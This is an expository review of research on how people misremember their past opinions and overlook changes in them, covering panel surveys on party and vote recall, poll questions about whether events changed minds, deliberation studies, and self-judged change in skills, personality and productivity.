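Across all four candidates, the current rating predicted the remembered one better than the May rating did. The standardized weights were 0.58 for the current rating and 0.37 for the May rating. Among people with the same May rating, a current rating one standard deviation higher went with a remembered rating 0.58 standard deviations higher. When 329 people tried to remember their autumn ratings in January 2017, the weights were almost identical, at 0.59 and 0.38. The earlier opinion therefore still helped predict the remembered one. The television experiment found no such link, perhaps because everyone in it had started at an extreme.

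Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The surer people were of their memory in the autumn, the closer it was to their current opinion. In January they read a short explanation of how current attitudes can distort memories of old ones, but they acknowledged in only 24% of their written replies that this might have happened to them. Some people whose rating of Trump or Clinton had moved by more than 30 points wrote that they felt as they always had.

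Remembered emotions follow a similar pattern. Ross Perot, an independent candidate for president, dropped out of the race in 1992 and came back several months later. Linda Levine asked his supporters how they felt when he dropped out, and published her study in 1997. Supporters who turned against him but later voted for him remembered less anger than they had reported at the time, while those who turned against him for good remembered their anger accurately. As with the control group in Bem and McConnell's experiment, this accuracy is weak evidence of a good memory.

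### What people did and what they were

People can recall an identity ("I was a Republican") or an action ("I voted for Trump"). Actions should be easier to remember correctly because they have dates and sometimes witnesses.

A Rhode Island study supports this. It began in 1959 with mothers and their infants, and the latest follow-up was in 2001. As adults, the children said whether they regularly went to a place of worship and whether they considered themselves religious, and they answered the same two questions about their childhood. David Hayward and colleagues published a comparison of the answers in 2012. According to Patheos' *Recollections of childhood religion* (2014), 10% of people changed their account of whether they had gone to church regularly as children, and 25% changed their account of whether they had been religious. Changes in whether people recalled being religious tended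 to follow their current religious identity, but changes in recalled attendance did not follow their current behaviour.

Patheos suggests that past behaviour is easier to explain away than past belief. A man who has stopped believing can keep his memory of going to church and say that his parents made him go.

Hayward and colleagues compared people's later memories with their earlier memories, not with anything they had said as children. The figures therefore show how much people's accounts changed during adulthood, but an account that never changed could have been wrong from the start. "Were you religious?" is also a vaguer question than "Did you go to church?", so some of the extra inconsistency may come from people interpreting it differently at different times.

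Older studies disagree about whether people remember facts better than attitudes. Smith describes one in which 17 Norwegian mothers recalled hard facts best, general wishes and attitudes less well, and anxieties worst. But when other researchers questioned elderly men in Iowa over a ten-year interval, they found no notable difference in how well the men recalled attitudes and facts. Agreement with the original answers ranged from 88% on the best-remembered item to 23% on the worst.

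In the 2016 study, people remembered which nominee they had wanted much better than people who had changed parties remembered their earlier one. About 90% of Democrats correctly recalled whether they had preferred Clinton. Among Republicans who had preferred someone other than Trump, 25% later said they had supported him, while 13% of his original supporters said they had supported someone else. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

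Recent polling suggests that people's reports of how they voted can change, even for a presidential election. The day after the 2024 election, the survey company Verasight asked its panel members how they had voted, and it asks people who join later when they sign up. In 2026 polling of registered voters, 6% of those recorded as Trump voters no longer said they had voted for him. Among the Trump voters who approved of his performance as president, 98% reported their vote correctly. Among the roughly 15% who disapproved, about a quarter did not, with 13% saying they had voted for Kamala Harris and 12% saying they hadn't voted.

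The same happened in the other direction. Of the recorded Harris voters who approved of Trump, 18% said they had voted for him, compared with 0.4% of those who disapproved. People who had voted for neither also tended to claim a vote for whichever side they now preferred.

About three-quarters of the disaffected Trump voters reported their vote correctly, whereas fewer than one in ten of the people who changed party between 1972 and 1976 reported the change. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since some of the Trump voters may never have liked him. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that people recall their past acts more accurately than their past identities.

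### Forgetting or not admitting

A person who gives a wrong answer about her past may have forgotten, or she may remember and not want to say. The errors about party loyalty look more like failures of memory. Few people would be ashamed to tell an interviewer that they used to be independents. Someone hiding a change would also presumably try to answer consistently, but a quarter of the 1972–76 panel contradicted themselves about whether they had ever changed.

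The 2016 study also gives little support to the idea that people hid their changes to look good. If they had, the bias should have been strongest among those who scored high on a questionnaire that detects overly flattering self-descriptions. The link between those scores and the bias was tiny in the first interval and absent in the second. People who said they valued consistency weren't more biased either, although this measure was crude, with only three questions.

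*Discrepancies in Past Presidential Vote* (Smith, 1982) reports that surveys consistently find too many people claiming to have voted, and too many claiming to have voted for the winner. Both answers are flattering, and people could easily give them knowing they were false. A simple wish to have backed the winner doesn't explain the 2024 errors, because many of those errors are denials of having voted for the winner.

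Embarrassment could explain these errors, since a voter who now thinks badly of Trump may not want to admit helping to elect him. It also seems unlikely that many people have forgotten whom they chose for president less than two years ago. The 12% who said they hadn't voted look more like people disowning their vote, because someone who filled a gap in memory with his present feelings might be expected to remember voting for Harris. But a voter who dislikes both candidates might sincerely imagine that he stayed at home. Pollsters could test this by telling half their respondents that their original answer is on file, as Goethals and Reckman told their students. If the errors largely disappeared in that half, most of them were probably not errors of memory.

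### How much of the recorded change was real?

The most serious objection to the panel evidence is that all of these comparisons treat the old survey answer as what the person thought at the time. If some of those answers were slips or guesses, then some of the change that people failed to remember never occurred, and some people who said they hadn't changed were right.

Political scientists have argued for decades about why people's survey answers are so unstable. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that some people's answers to the same question varied almost randomly from one interview to the next. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and were picking an answer because someone had asked. He called these answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable opinions, and that their answers vary because survey questions measure those opinions badly.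 Zaller and Feldman use the term "true attitudes" for the stable opinions in Achen's account.

Suppose a man's answers on welfare spending differ between two interviews, and he says his view hasn't changed. He is probably right on Achen's account, but on Converse's he may have had no view at either date, so he would have no earlier view to remember correctly or incorrectly.

One test compares people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. If badly designed questions cause the instability, both groups should be about equally unstable. If the cause is that people lack opinions, the less informed group should be less stable. Some researchers find hardly any difference between the groups, and others find one, though it is often small.

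Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, approach the problem from the other end, and ask what a panel can reveal about change in individuals if each person has a true position and every answer contains some error. They point out that an average change is the product of three things: the share of people who changed, the average size of their changes, and how far the changes went in the same direction. Very different histories can therefore give the same average, as in this invented example with 100 people:

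| What happened | Share who changed | Average size | Net direction | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moved up by 0.2 points | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 people moved up by 1 point | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 40 moved up by 1 point, 20 moved down by 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 |

Random error in survey answers makes it hard to tell these cases apart by looking at each person. Someone whose opinion stayed the same can appear to have changed it, and someone whose opinion changed can appear to have kept it.

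Keskintürk and colleagues simulate many artificial panels, each with its own combination of the three quantities and its own amount of error, and keep those that resemble the real data. One of their examples is support for legalizing marijuana, which rose from about 35% of American adults in 2006 to nearly 60% within ten years. They find that the panel data fit both many people becoming somewhat more favourable and a few switching sides completely. The method can narrow down how many people changed and by how much, but it can reliably identify who changed only under very limited conditions.

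Noise in survey answers is a problem for anyone testing memory of opinion change, because counting how many changers recalled a change requires knowing who changed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein's results are especially vulnerable to this problem. The average voter's rating of welfare reform moved by 20 points, up or down, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the average change was less than 2 points. Noise alone would produce this pattern, and it would also explain why recalled change was unrelated to recorded change.

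Lowenthal and Loewenstein accept that measurement error could explain some or even all of their results, but they think most of the change was real. They point out that voters with extreme ratings changed them least, and that voters who expected to change were somewhat more likely to do so. Measurement error could also produce both patterns. A voter who detests Dole will rate him 0 both times, while one with no firm opinion might give erratic ratings and sensibly predict that her rating will change.

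The findings on party loyalty are much harder to explain away. In the 1972–76 panel, 8.9% of those whose answers changed reported a change, against 3.9% of those whose answers didn't. Suppose that some of the recorded changes were errors, and that the people behind those errors reported a change at the same 3.9% rate as everyone else who hadn't changed. It is then possible to work out how good the memory of the real changers must have been:

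| Share of recorded changes that were real | Real changers who reported the change |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| Half | 14% |
| A quarter | 24% |
| One in twenty | about 100% |

People can have remembered their changes of party well only if about 95% of the recorded changes never happened. Achen's side of the argument makes a good deal of error plausible, but 95% is a lot for a question as familiar as which party one supports.

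Noise alone can't explain the 2016 results either. If people's opinions of the candidates had been stable and both ratings equally noisy, the earlier and current ratings should have predicted the remembered one about equally well, but the current rating predicted it better. This may be partly because people had just given the current rating, although the television experiment suggests that question order matters little.

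The 2024 vote figures are partly open to the objection, because small recording errors are concentrated among people whose recorded vote seems at odds with their opinions. In a hypothetical poll of 1,000 Trump voters and 1,000 Harris voters, 40 of the Harris voters approve of Trump. If 10 Trump voters who approve of him clicked "Harris" by mistake when they first reported their vote, the file will show 50 Harris voters who approve of Trump. When those 10 later correctly report voting for Trump, 20% of the 50 will appear to have misremembered, which is close to the 18% in the actual poll.

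The same rate of mistakes explains less among recorded Trump voters who disapprove of him. If 150 of the 1,000 Trump voters disapprove, 10 Harris voters wrongly recorded as Trump voters would make up about 6% of this group. That is less than half of the 13% who said they had voted for Harris.

Asking the same people at least three times helps to separate real changes of opinion from random variation in their answers. Someone who changed her mind once and kept her new view should answer no, yes, yes, whereas someone who answers erratically is just as likely to say no, yes, no. Three answers from one person prove little, but if more people in a large panel answered no, yes, yes than no, yes, no, that would show that some of the change was real.

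## Asking people directly whether their opinions changed

A panel survey takes years and requires asking the right question at the start. Pollsters who want to know how a scandal affected public opinion usually have no earlier answers from the same people, so they ask people directly whether the scandal changed their minds. In 2017, Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in Alabama's special US Senate election, was accused of sexual misconduct against four underage girls. A polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Of these voters, 38% said less likely, 33% said it made no difference, and 29% said more likely. Among evangelical Christians, more people said "more likely" than "less likely".

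Many commentators took these answers literally and deplored the voters who apparently liked Moore better because of the accusations. Graham and Coppock (2021) suggest in *Asking About Attitude Change* that many of these voters had supported Moore all along and chose "more likely" because it was the closest available way to say they still did. Psychologists call answering a different question from the one asked "response substitution". In a standard example, a diner who liked a restaurant's service but hated the food rates the service "terrible" because he wants to complain about the food.

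If that is what happened in Alabama, the voters were wrong about how the allegations had affected them but right about whom they supported. Some of the 29% may also have described the effect correctly, since a voter who thought the allegations were a smear might have rallied to Moore. The poll can't separate the two groups. Even if the 29% are read as "people who support him anyway", the figure doesn't show how many supporters Moore lost because of the allegations.

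Graham and Coppock document nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. The earliest they know of, from 1954, concerns the effect of Senator Joseph McCarthy's support on a politician's chances. During the debate over Barack Obama's health care reform, Gallup and USA Today asked whether protests at town hall meetings had made people more sympathetic to the protesters. Among Republicans, 51% said yes, compared with 17% of Democrats, and the newspaper reported that the protests had succeeded in increasing opposition. David Axelrod, an adviser to Obama, objected that the people who now sympathized had probably been on the protesters' side from the start.

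### What the question asks people to work out

To answer "Did this change your mind?", a person needs more than a good memory. She has to know what she thinks now, work out what she would think if the event had never happened, and compare the two. Graham and Coppock write Y(1) for the opinion she would express if she knew about the event and Y(0) for the opinion she would express if she didn't. The effect of the event on her is Y(1) − Y(0). A question that offers "more", "less" and "no difference" asks only for the sign of that number.

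For someone who knows about the event, Y(1) is her current position, C, but Y(0) is not the same as her earlier position, E. Suppose the woman in the rent-control example, who moved from 2 to 6, read a report in between, and her new friends would have brought her to 5 without it. Her opinion changed by 4 points, but the report accounts for only 1 of them. The report's effect can also be larger than the change over time. If a man was at 6 on both dates but would have dropped to 3 without the report, his opinion did not change, yet the report made a difference of 3 points.

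Even someone who remembered E perfectly would therefore have to guess Y(0), and people tend to remember E as closer to their current opinion than it was.

### Letting people state their opinion first

If people use a question about change to express their present opinion, giving them another place to express it should alter their answers. Graham and Coppock tested this in a May 2018 survey of 417 Americans, using eight pieces of information, mostly about little-known state politicians. One of these politicians was Tony Cornish, a former Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Participants read a short description of his career, the accusation and his denial.

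One randomly chosen group then immediately said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Another group first said how likely they would be to support him against a moderate Democrat. The percentages below come from *Errata*, a later note that corrects two swapped column headings in the paper's appendix.

| | More likely | Less likely | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, change question only | 2% | 87% | 11% |
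| Democrats, own opinion first | 2% | 63% | 35% |
| Republicans, change question only | 19% | 24% | 57% |
| Republicans, own opinion first | 9% | 38% | 53% |

Democrats who had already said what they thought of Cornish were much less likely to claim that the accusation had lowered their opinion of him. About as many Republicans claimed a change whether or not they had stated an opinion first, and a larger share of those who had stated one said that the accusation had lost Cornish their support. If stating an opinion first simply made people more cautious about claiming any change, more Republicans should have answered "no change" too. Each row contains only 37 to 53 people, and the difference among Republicans could be due to chance.

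Graham and Coppock repeated the test in a larger survey about public comments by Robert Mueller, who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. Across all nine topics, when people stated an opinion first, the share who claimed any change fell by 10 percentage points. According to *Errata*, the drop was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, who have less of a party line to express. The effect also varied by topic. The share of Republicans who said a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law made them more supportive of it fell from 70% to 30%, but their answers about the death penalty hardly changed.

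### Asking what people would have thought

Graham and Coppock propose asking people two questions about their opinion instead of asking whether it changed. In late 2019, they reminded people that Donald Trump had withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. People rated their support for impeaching Trump from 1 to 7, then gave the rating they would have given if they hadn't known about Ukraine. The difference between the two ratings is each person's estimate of how much the news affected their support. Of about 4,000 answers, 72% showed no difference, and the average difference was 0.16 points towards impeachment.

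There is no way to check that figure, because almost everyone must have heard the news. Few people outside Minnesota had heard of Tony Cornish, so Graham and Coppock could build an experiment into the survey. They randomly divided a third group of participants into two halves, one of which read the description with the accusation and the other without it. All the participants in this group then rated their support for Cornish on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two halves' average ratings is an unbiased estimate of the accusation's average effect. Participants then guessed how they would have answered in the other half. Those who had not seen the accusation read it first.

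| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question (% "more" minus % "less") | −85 | −5 |
| Change question after own opinion (same units) | −61 | −30 |
| Counterfactual question (scale points) | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomized comparison (scale points) | 0.02 | −2.01 |

The accusation greatly reduced Republicans' support for Cornish but apparently didn't reduce Democrats' support, which was probably already low. Answers to the change question suggest nearly the opposite. Answers to the counterfactual question correctly show a larger loss among Republicans, but they understate that loss by almost a full point and overstate the loss among Democrats by half a point.

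The change question gives a balance of percentages, so its error can't be expressed in scale points. Graham and Coppock instead compare the sign of each question's result with the sign of the experiment's, for ten pieces of information and two parties. The change question had the opposite sign from the experiment in 12 of 20 cases, and the counterfactual question did in 3. They report that in all three of those, neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. *Errata* reduces that count to two, because the Democrats' −0.49 for Cornish is clearly below zero.

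Counting signs is a rough test because when an effect is close to zero, chance largely determines the sign of the experimental estimate, and any method would then be "wrong" about half the time. The counterfactual estimates also reuse the answers that make up the experimental benchmark, which may help the two agree. The effect sizes are stronger evidence against the change question. In the tax example, 70% of Republicans said that the information made them more supportive and none said it made them less supportive, while 58% of Democrats said it made them less supportive. The experiment found only small effects in both parties, which could have been due to chance.

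In another case, answers to the change question correctly showed that a politician had lost support in both parties, but wrongly suggested that he had lost more among Republicans. Ricardo Lara, a Democratic state senator in California, had blocked a bill to protect staff who made allegations of sexual misconduct. Asked directly, 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats said that this made them less likely to support him. In an experiment, however, his support fell by 0.95 points among Democrats and 0.37 among Republicans. The counterfactual question gave similar estimates of 0.88 and 0.30. *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2025) cites both sets of estimates in defence of the counterfactual question.

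That is one of the method's better results. In 6 of the 20 comparisons, the counterfactual estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance would explain. The other 14 could also contain sizeable undetected errors, since the experimental estimates for Cornish had a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way.

Even where the averages agree, the method measures what people *believe* influenced them. It subtracts a guess about Y(0) from Y(1), just as recalled change subtracts a recalled position from the current one. People can base that guess on general assumptions, such as that a sex scandal always reduces support for a politician. This may be why Democrats reported a drop in support for Cornish that hadn't happened. The experiment also checks only averages, in which individual errors can cancel out.

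Imagining a different opinion could conceivably change a person's real one, as confabulating an opinion sometimes does. Coppock and colleagues found no sign of this for party loyalty. They asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse, and then to say which party they would identify with. Of the partisans who imagined events that favoured the other party, 12% said they would switch, compared with 5% of those who imagined things carrying on as usual. The researchers then asked about participants' actual loyalty, which had not changed. An opinion about an unknown state legislator might change more easily.

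### Two discussions in Finland

Direct questions might work better when people have spent hours thinking about an issue with others. Supporters of deliberative democracy hope that citizens who discuss a question carefully will change their minds because they have heard a better argument, and people who do so ought to notice the change. Hellquist (2023), in *On Deliberators' Awareness of Attitude Transformation*, says that researchers have paid little attention to whether people notice.

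In southwestern Finland, 135 people met for a day in 2006 to discuss whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant, and 207 people met for two days in 2012 to discuss immigration. Participants received information packs and talked in small groups with trained moderators. They answered the same questions before and after the event, eight about nuclear power or 14 about immigration. They also said whether their position had changed, and at each event just over a fifth agreed that it had.

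The two groups answered slightly different questions. The first group judged whether their position had changed "during" the event, which can be checked by comparing their answers before and after it. The second judged whether their position had changed "as a result of the discussions", a causal claim that could be checked properly only by comparing them with similar people who had stayed at home.

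Researchers later compared these reports with three measures of actual change:

| Measured change | Correlation with reported change, nuclear power | Correlation with reported change, immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Net movement for or against | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Number of questions on which the person changed sides | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Number of questions on which the person became more extreme | −0.32 | −0.20 |

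They concluded that people were mostly unaware of how their opinions had changed. The first row is poor evidence for this. Participants who moved strongly against nuclear power have large negative scores and those who moved strongly in favour have large positive ones, but both groups should say that their position changed. When movements in the two directions nearly balance, the correlation will be low even if people report their changes accurately. If the scores followed a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, participants whose answers exactly tracked how far they moved would have produced correlations of only about 0.2 and 0.5.

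The second row doesn't have this problem. People who said their position on nuclear power had changed had switched sides on an average of 2.8 of the eight questions, compared with 1.8 for those who said it hadn't. For immigration, the averages were 3.1 and 1.9 of 14 questions. So people had some idea of whether their opinions had changed, but those who reported no change had still switched sides on almost two questions. Some of those switches will have come from random variation in survey answers, since a step from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" was enough to count. The nuclear power result is also fragile, because a rank correlation, which gives less weight to a few unusual people, is about zero (−0.01).

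The negative correlations in the third row are the most surprising. The researchers suggest that people become more extreme without noticing. A simpler explanation is that someone who was somewhat against immigration and is now firmly against it can reasonably say that her position is the same, since she opposed it both times.

On any one question, a person who became more extreme can't also have softened or changed sides, so the people with low extremity scores include those who did. If these people correctly said that they had changed, their answers would push the correlation below zero. The correlation may therefore make people whose views hardened seem less aware of the change than they were.

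A second question gives a rough test of the explanation about wording. Participants also said whether their *views* had changed, a word that might cover a change in strength. If the word "position" were the whole problem, the correlations between participants' answers and growing more extreme should have been closer to zero for this question. For nuclear power, the correlation did move from −0.32 to −0.16. But the second question asked about energy policy in general, and 45% agreed that their views had changed, twice as many as had said that their position on nuclear power had changed. For immigration, the correlation moved away from zero, from −0.20 to −0.28. The wording may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. Asking participants whether they now felt more strongly than before would have been a fairer test of whether they had noticed the change.

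The organizers had also varied the discussions. Half the nuclear power groups wrote a joint statement instead of voting, and some immigration groups mixed supporters and opponents while others contained only one side. Neither difference clearly affected how well people's reports matched their answers.

### Reports of becoming more extreme

In one experiment, people said their views on the death penalty had become more extreme. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half strongly in favour of the death penalty and half strongly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, with criticisms of both. Students rated how much their own attitude had changed on a scale from −8 to 8. By the end, supporters reported having moved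 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

Psychologists have often cited this as evidence that the same mixed information drives opposing sides apart. Response substitution could produce the same ratings, because a student asked how her attitude has changed may choose a positive number to say that she supports the death penalty. But it can't explain all the ratings. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards the death penalty after reading only the result of the study that found deterrence, and 0.9 points away from it after reading the details and criticisms.

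Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993, *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*) compared people's reports of how their opinions had changed with ratings they gave before and after. On capital punishment, people again reported moving apart, but their ratings showed no such movement. On affirmative action, people didn't report moving apart. Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto studied the issue again in 1997, in research on stereotypes. By 2018, no replication that compared separate before-and-after ratings had found the two sides moving apart overall.

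People do sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but in their 1996 paper, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao describe this as infrequent. Studies can easily lump together people whose moderate views become extreme and people who start out neutral and merely form an opinion, so Kuhn and Lao distinguish between the two groups.

Before-and-after ratings could also fail to show real polarization. Students chosen for their strong opinions may already be at the end of the scale and unable to report a stronger view. Regression to the mean could also cancel out a real shift towards the extreme.

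Comparing randomly assigned groups removes regression to the mean, as in the spanking experiments. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, argue that only random assignment can show what effect the evidence had. In one of their three experiments, participants read different combinations of studies for and against the death penalty. A separate *Errata* note gives the number of participants as 686 and corrects several estimates. Reading two favourable studies rather than two unfavourable ones made supporters of the death penalty an estimated 0.68 scale points more in favour of it, and opponents an estimated 0.23 points. Both sides moved in the direction of the evidence, although neither kind of study had a statistically significant effect on opponents.

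Averages like these can't rule out that a few people moved the other way. But *Confronting Core Issues* also describes recent studies in which such reactions were rare, including one that covered more than 50 political claims.

The experiment included 118 people who read the same mixture of evidence as the Stanford students. Like the students, they reported moving further apart, supporters by 2.6 points in favour and opponents by 3.1 points against. Yet when the researchers compared the self-reports of groups randomly assigned to read different evidence, both sides appeared to move with the evidence. If supporters tend to answer "more in favour" because they are already in favour, they should do so about equally whichever studies they read, so subtracting one group's average from another's removes the effect of that habit. The Alabama pollsters couldn't make this comparison because they asked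 all their respondents about the same allegations.

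## Judging change in one's own ability, reasoning and character

Few people join a discussion of school bussing expecting to change their politics, but most people who take a course expect to improve at something. On Ross's theory, that expectation should lead them to overestimate how much they have changed, rather than underestimate it as people usually do. A student who has forgotten how well she used to study, and who assumes the course helped, will infer from her present skill that she started out worse than she did.

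Suppose she rated her study skills 5 out of 10 before the course, gives the same rating afterwards, and recalls having started at 3. She remembers improving by 2 points, although her rating didn't change. The recall shift is undefined here because it would require dividing by 0, so the useful number is R − E, which is 3 − 5 = −2. If her rating had risen to 6 and she still recalled starting at 3, the recall shift would be (3 − 5) / (6 − 5) = −2, and she would remember three times as much improvement as she had recorded.

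### A course that didn't raise grades

In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross published an experiment on how people judge change in their own abilities. University students who wanted help with studying rated their study skills and were then randomly assigned to take a course immediately or join a waiting list. After the course, both groups tried to recall their initial ratings.

The students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they really had. The waiting-list students made no systematic error. The course students also reported more improvement and expected better grades, but their grades turned out no better than the other group's. Six months later, the course students, but not the waiting-list students, remembered their grades for that term as higher than they had been.

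Both groups had wanted help and had waited equally long, so simple forgetting and regression to the mean can't explain the difference between them. The waiting-list students' accuracy is only weak evidence of good memory, as with the control group in Bem and McConnell's experiment.

Grades are a rough test of study skills because they also depend on the subject, the examiner and how hard the student works. Differences in these could easily hide a small benefit from the course. The misremembered grades are harder to dispute, because a grade doesn't depend on how a student understands a rating scale.

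The experiment doesn't show why the students remembered a worse start. They may have assumed that courses work, or wanted to feel that their time had been well spent. Comparing them with the waiting-list students doesn't separate these explanations, because the waiting-list students had no course to believe in and had put no time into one.

### Being hard on one's former self

People may also think poorly of their former selves without having taken any course. Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, proposed that people protect a good opinion of themselves by criticizing their distant past selves and complimenting their recent ones. In two of their six studies, participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves. Those participants might really have improved, but in the third study, participants judged their past selves to be worse even though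 ratings made at the time showed no improvement.

In two further studies, people saw more improvement in themselves than in acquaintances or siblings over the same period. A belief that everyone matures with age would not predict that difference, but the difference might arise because people know much more about their own embarrassing moments than about other people's.

Later work has questioned both the motive and the finding. In *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024) assume that good qualities are common and much alike, while bad ones are rarer and more varied. People who compare themselves with their former selves should then find mostly good qualities when they look for similarities and more bad ones when they look for differences, even if they have no wish to feel superior. Across six experiments with 1,796 people, the researchers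 found no evidence for the self-protection explanation. If they are right, the question "how have you changed?" biases the answer by asking for differences.

Wilson and Ross also reported that how much people disparage their past selves depends on how distant the past feels. *Change Over Time*, a student paper, tried to repeat this finding by making a date three and a half months earlier seem near or far. Participants rated themselves, people close to them and acquaintances just as highly in the past as in the present, however distant the date seemed. One student project can't overturn six studies, but it is a reason to doubt that people disparage their past selves over every interval and in every setting.

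How people picture a past event also affects how much they think they have changed. In experiments reported by Lisa Libby, Richard Eibach and Thomas Gilovich in 2005, people pictured a scene from their past either through their own eyes or as an onlooker would have seen it. Taking the onlooker's view led people inclined to look for change to judge that they had changed more, and those inclined to look for continuity to judge that they had changed less.

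The researchers told people which view to take, so the amount of real change should have been about the same in both groups, and the view itself must have affected their judgements. The experiments show that two people with identical histories could sincerely give different accounts of how much they have changed, but not which view gives the more accurate account.

### Progress people expected but didn't remember

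Expecting to improve doesn't always lead people to remember improving. The clearest evidence is in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, which compared the same young adults' predictions, current ratings and recollections. One group of 155 students answered questions about their personality and values a year apart. Another group of 203 answered them four months apart, just before and after finishing college, and also took a ten-question general knowledge test each time.

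At the start, the participants predicted more improvement than they later showed. If people filled gaps in their memory with the same expectation, they should later have remembered too much improvement. The first group did, for both personality and values, but on every measure the second group recalled no more improvement than it had shown. The two groups combined showed no reliable bias (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations).

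Both groups underestimated how much they had changed, whether for better or worse. On most measures, about as many people had got worse as had improved, and by similar amounts, so the average change was near zero. People remembered their own changes as about half a standard deviation smaller than they were.

Part of that shrinkage probably comes from noise in the recorded scores. The one measure on which people did not underestimate their change was a ten-item personality questionnaire. When other people answered it twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the five-item version. The knowledge test has objective answers, but it is noisy too, because lucky guesses can move a person's score out of ten by a point or two.

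### Do students know how much they have learned?

Colleges often ask students how much they gained in writing, critical thinking or understanding of other people, and use the answers as evidence of learning. In 2010, Nicholas Bowman compared such reports with changes measured over the first year in more than 3,000 students at 19 American institutions. Some of the measures were tests, including one of critical thinking, and others were ratings that students gave at the start and end of the year.

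The correlations between reported and measured gains were small or close to zero. The two measures also led to different conclusions about what had helped students learn, so a college that relied on reported gains could credit the wrong teaching methods. Bowman repeated the comparison at a wider range of institutions and reported in 2011 that students' accounts of their gains again matched the measured gains poorly.

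A weak correlation was to be expected to some extent, because a gain is the difference between two imperfect scores. If both tests are equally reliable and equally spread out, then

reliability of the gain = (reliability of the tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose a critical thinking test has a reliability of 0.8, and students' scores at the start and end of the year correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the gain is then (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33. Even if students reported their true gains perfectly, their reports would correlate with their measured gains at only about 0.58, the square root of 0.33. If their reports correlated with their true gains at 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.17.

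A correlation of 0.17 would therefore be consistent with some self-knowledge, but correlations of virtually zero suggest very little. Response substitution may also play a part here, if a student says she gained a great deal because she enjoyed her first year and thinks of herself as a good critical thinker. Students may also have learned things that the test didn't cover, in which case a low correlation is partly due to the test's limits.

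### Personality

People are better at judging change in their personality. In a study published in 2005, Richard Robins and colleagues measured students' personalities over four years of college and compared the measured changes with those the students perceived. Perceived and measured change matched in general direction, as students on the whole became more mature and believed that they had. The match was moderate for which students had changed most on a given trait.

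The 16-week study described earlier also found moderate agreement, though many individual reports had the direction wrong. Unlike with critical thinking, measured and remembered changes in personality usually both come from self-ratings. A student who likes to describe herself as conscientious can do so in both her final rating and her account of how she has changed, and the two will agree partly for that reason. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bowman also found little agreement for changes measured by repeated self-ratings. Students may be better at judging whether they have become less anxious than whether they now reason better, since they can feel anxiety but usually don't notice bad reasoning.

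### Working from home

Self-ratings of productivity became important in 2020, when employers had to judge whether home working was going well. For *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, Stroom (2025) surveyed 772 Dutch home workers in June 2020 and again around the beginning of December. In the second survey, they rated their current situation and then recalled their situation in June. Each rating combined several questions, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. The first three columns below show medians.

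| | June, recorded (E) | Second survey (C) | June, recalled (R) | Recollections closer to C than to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 7.05 | 6.95 | 6.90 | 62% |
| Productivity as seen by others | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 81% |
| Stress and irritability | 3.71 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 69% |
| Relations with colleagues | 7.00 | 6.67 | 7.00 | 74% |
| Satisfaction outside work | 7.00 | 6.33 | 6.67 | 60% |

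The last column shows that recalled ratings shifted towards current ones, as in the studies of political opinion. After allowing for people's circumstances, each extra point on the current productivity rating went with 0.49 extra points on the recalled rating, compared with 0.32 for each extra point on the June rating. For productivity as seen by others, the figures were 0.73 and 0.12.

Satisfaction outside work is the only rating in the table that changed enough for a recall shift to mean much, and that shift is about 0.5 when calculated from the medians. The change in productivity was not statistically significant, and neither was the average error in people's recollections of it (p = 0.15), although the abstract lists it among the five ratings that people remembered as lower than they had been.

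The stress ratings don't fit a simple drift, because people remembered June's score as lower than both the recorded score and the current one. They therefore remembered a change that their ratings don't show. Stroom describes this change as an improvement, but the article doesn't specify whether higher scores mean more stress. If they do, people remembered June as calmer and thought their stress had got worse.

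Stroom argues that recalled trends are still informative. In both surveys people also recalled how things had been in March, and the two recollections of March differed by about as much as the recorded and recalled scores for June. All the recalled levels seem to have dropped by a similar amount, which would preserve the differences between them. But no one had recorded these people's ratings in March, so the comparison shows only that their recollections were fairly consistent. It also doesn't help with the comparison employers care about, which is between a past that workers recall and a present they rate directly.

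Workers in surveys have claimed to be more productive at home, by 7.4% in one American sample of about 13,000, while studies of actual output often find a loss. Stroom suggests that errors of memory could partly explain the gap. Remembering the past as more like the present can't explain all of it, because that shrinks remembered change. A worker whose output fell at home might come to think it had stayed the same, but she would need another reason to report a gain, such as wanting to keep working from home. Stroom's study has no output data, so it can't show whether people's ratings were accurate in June or in the second survey.

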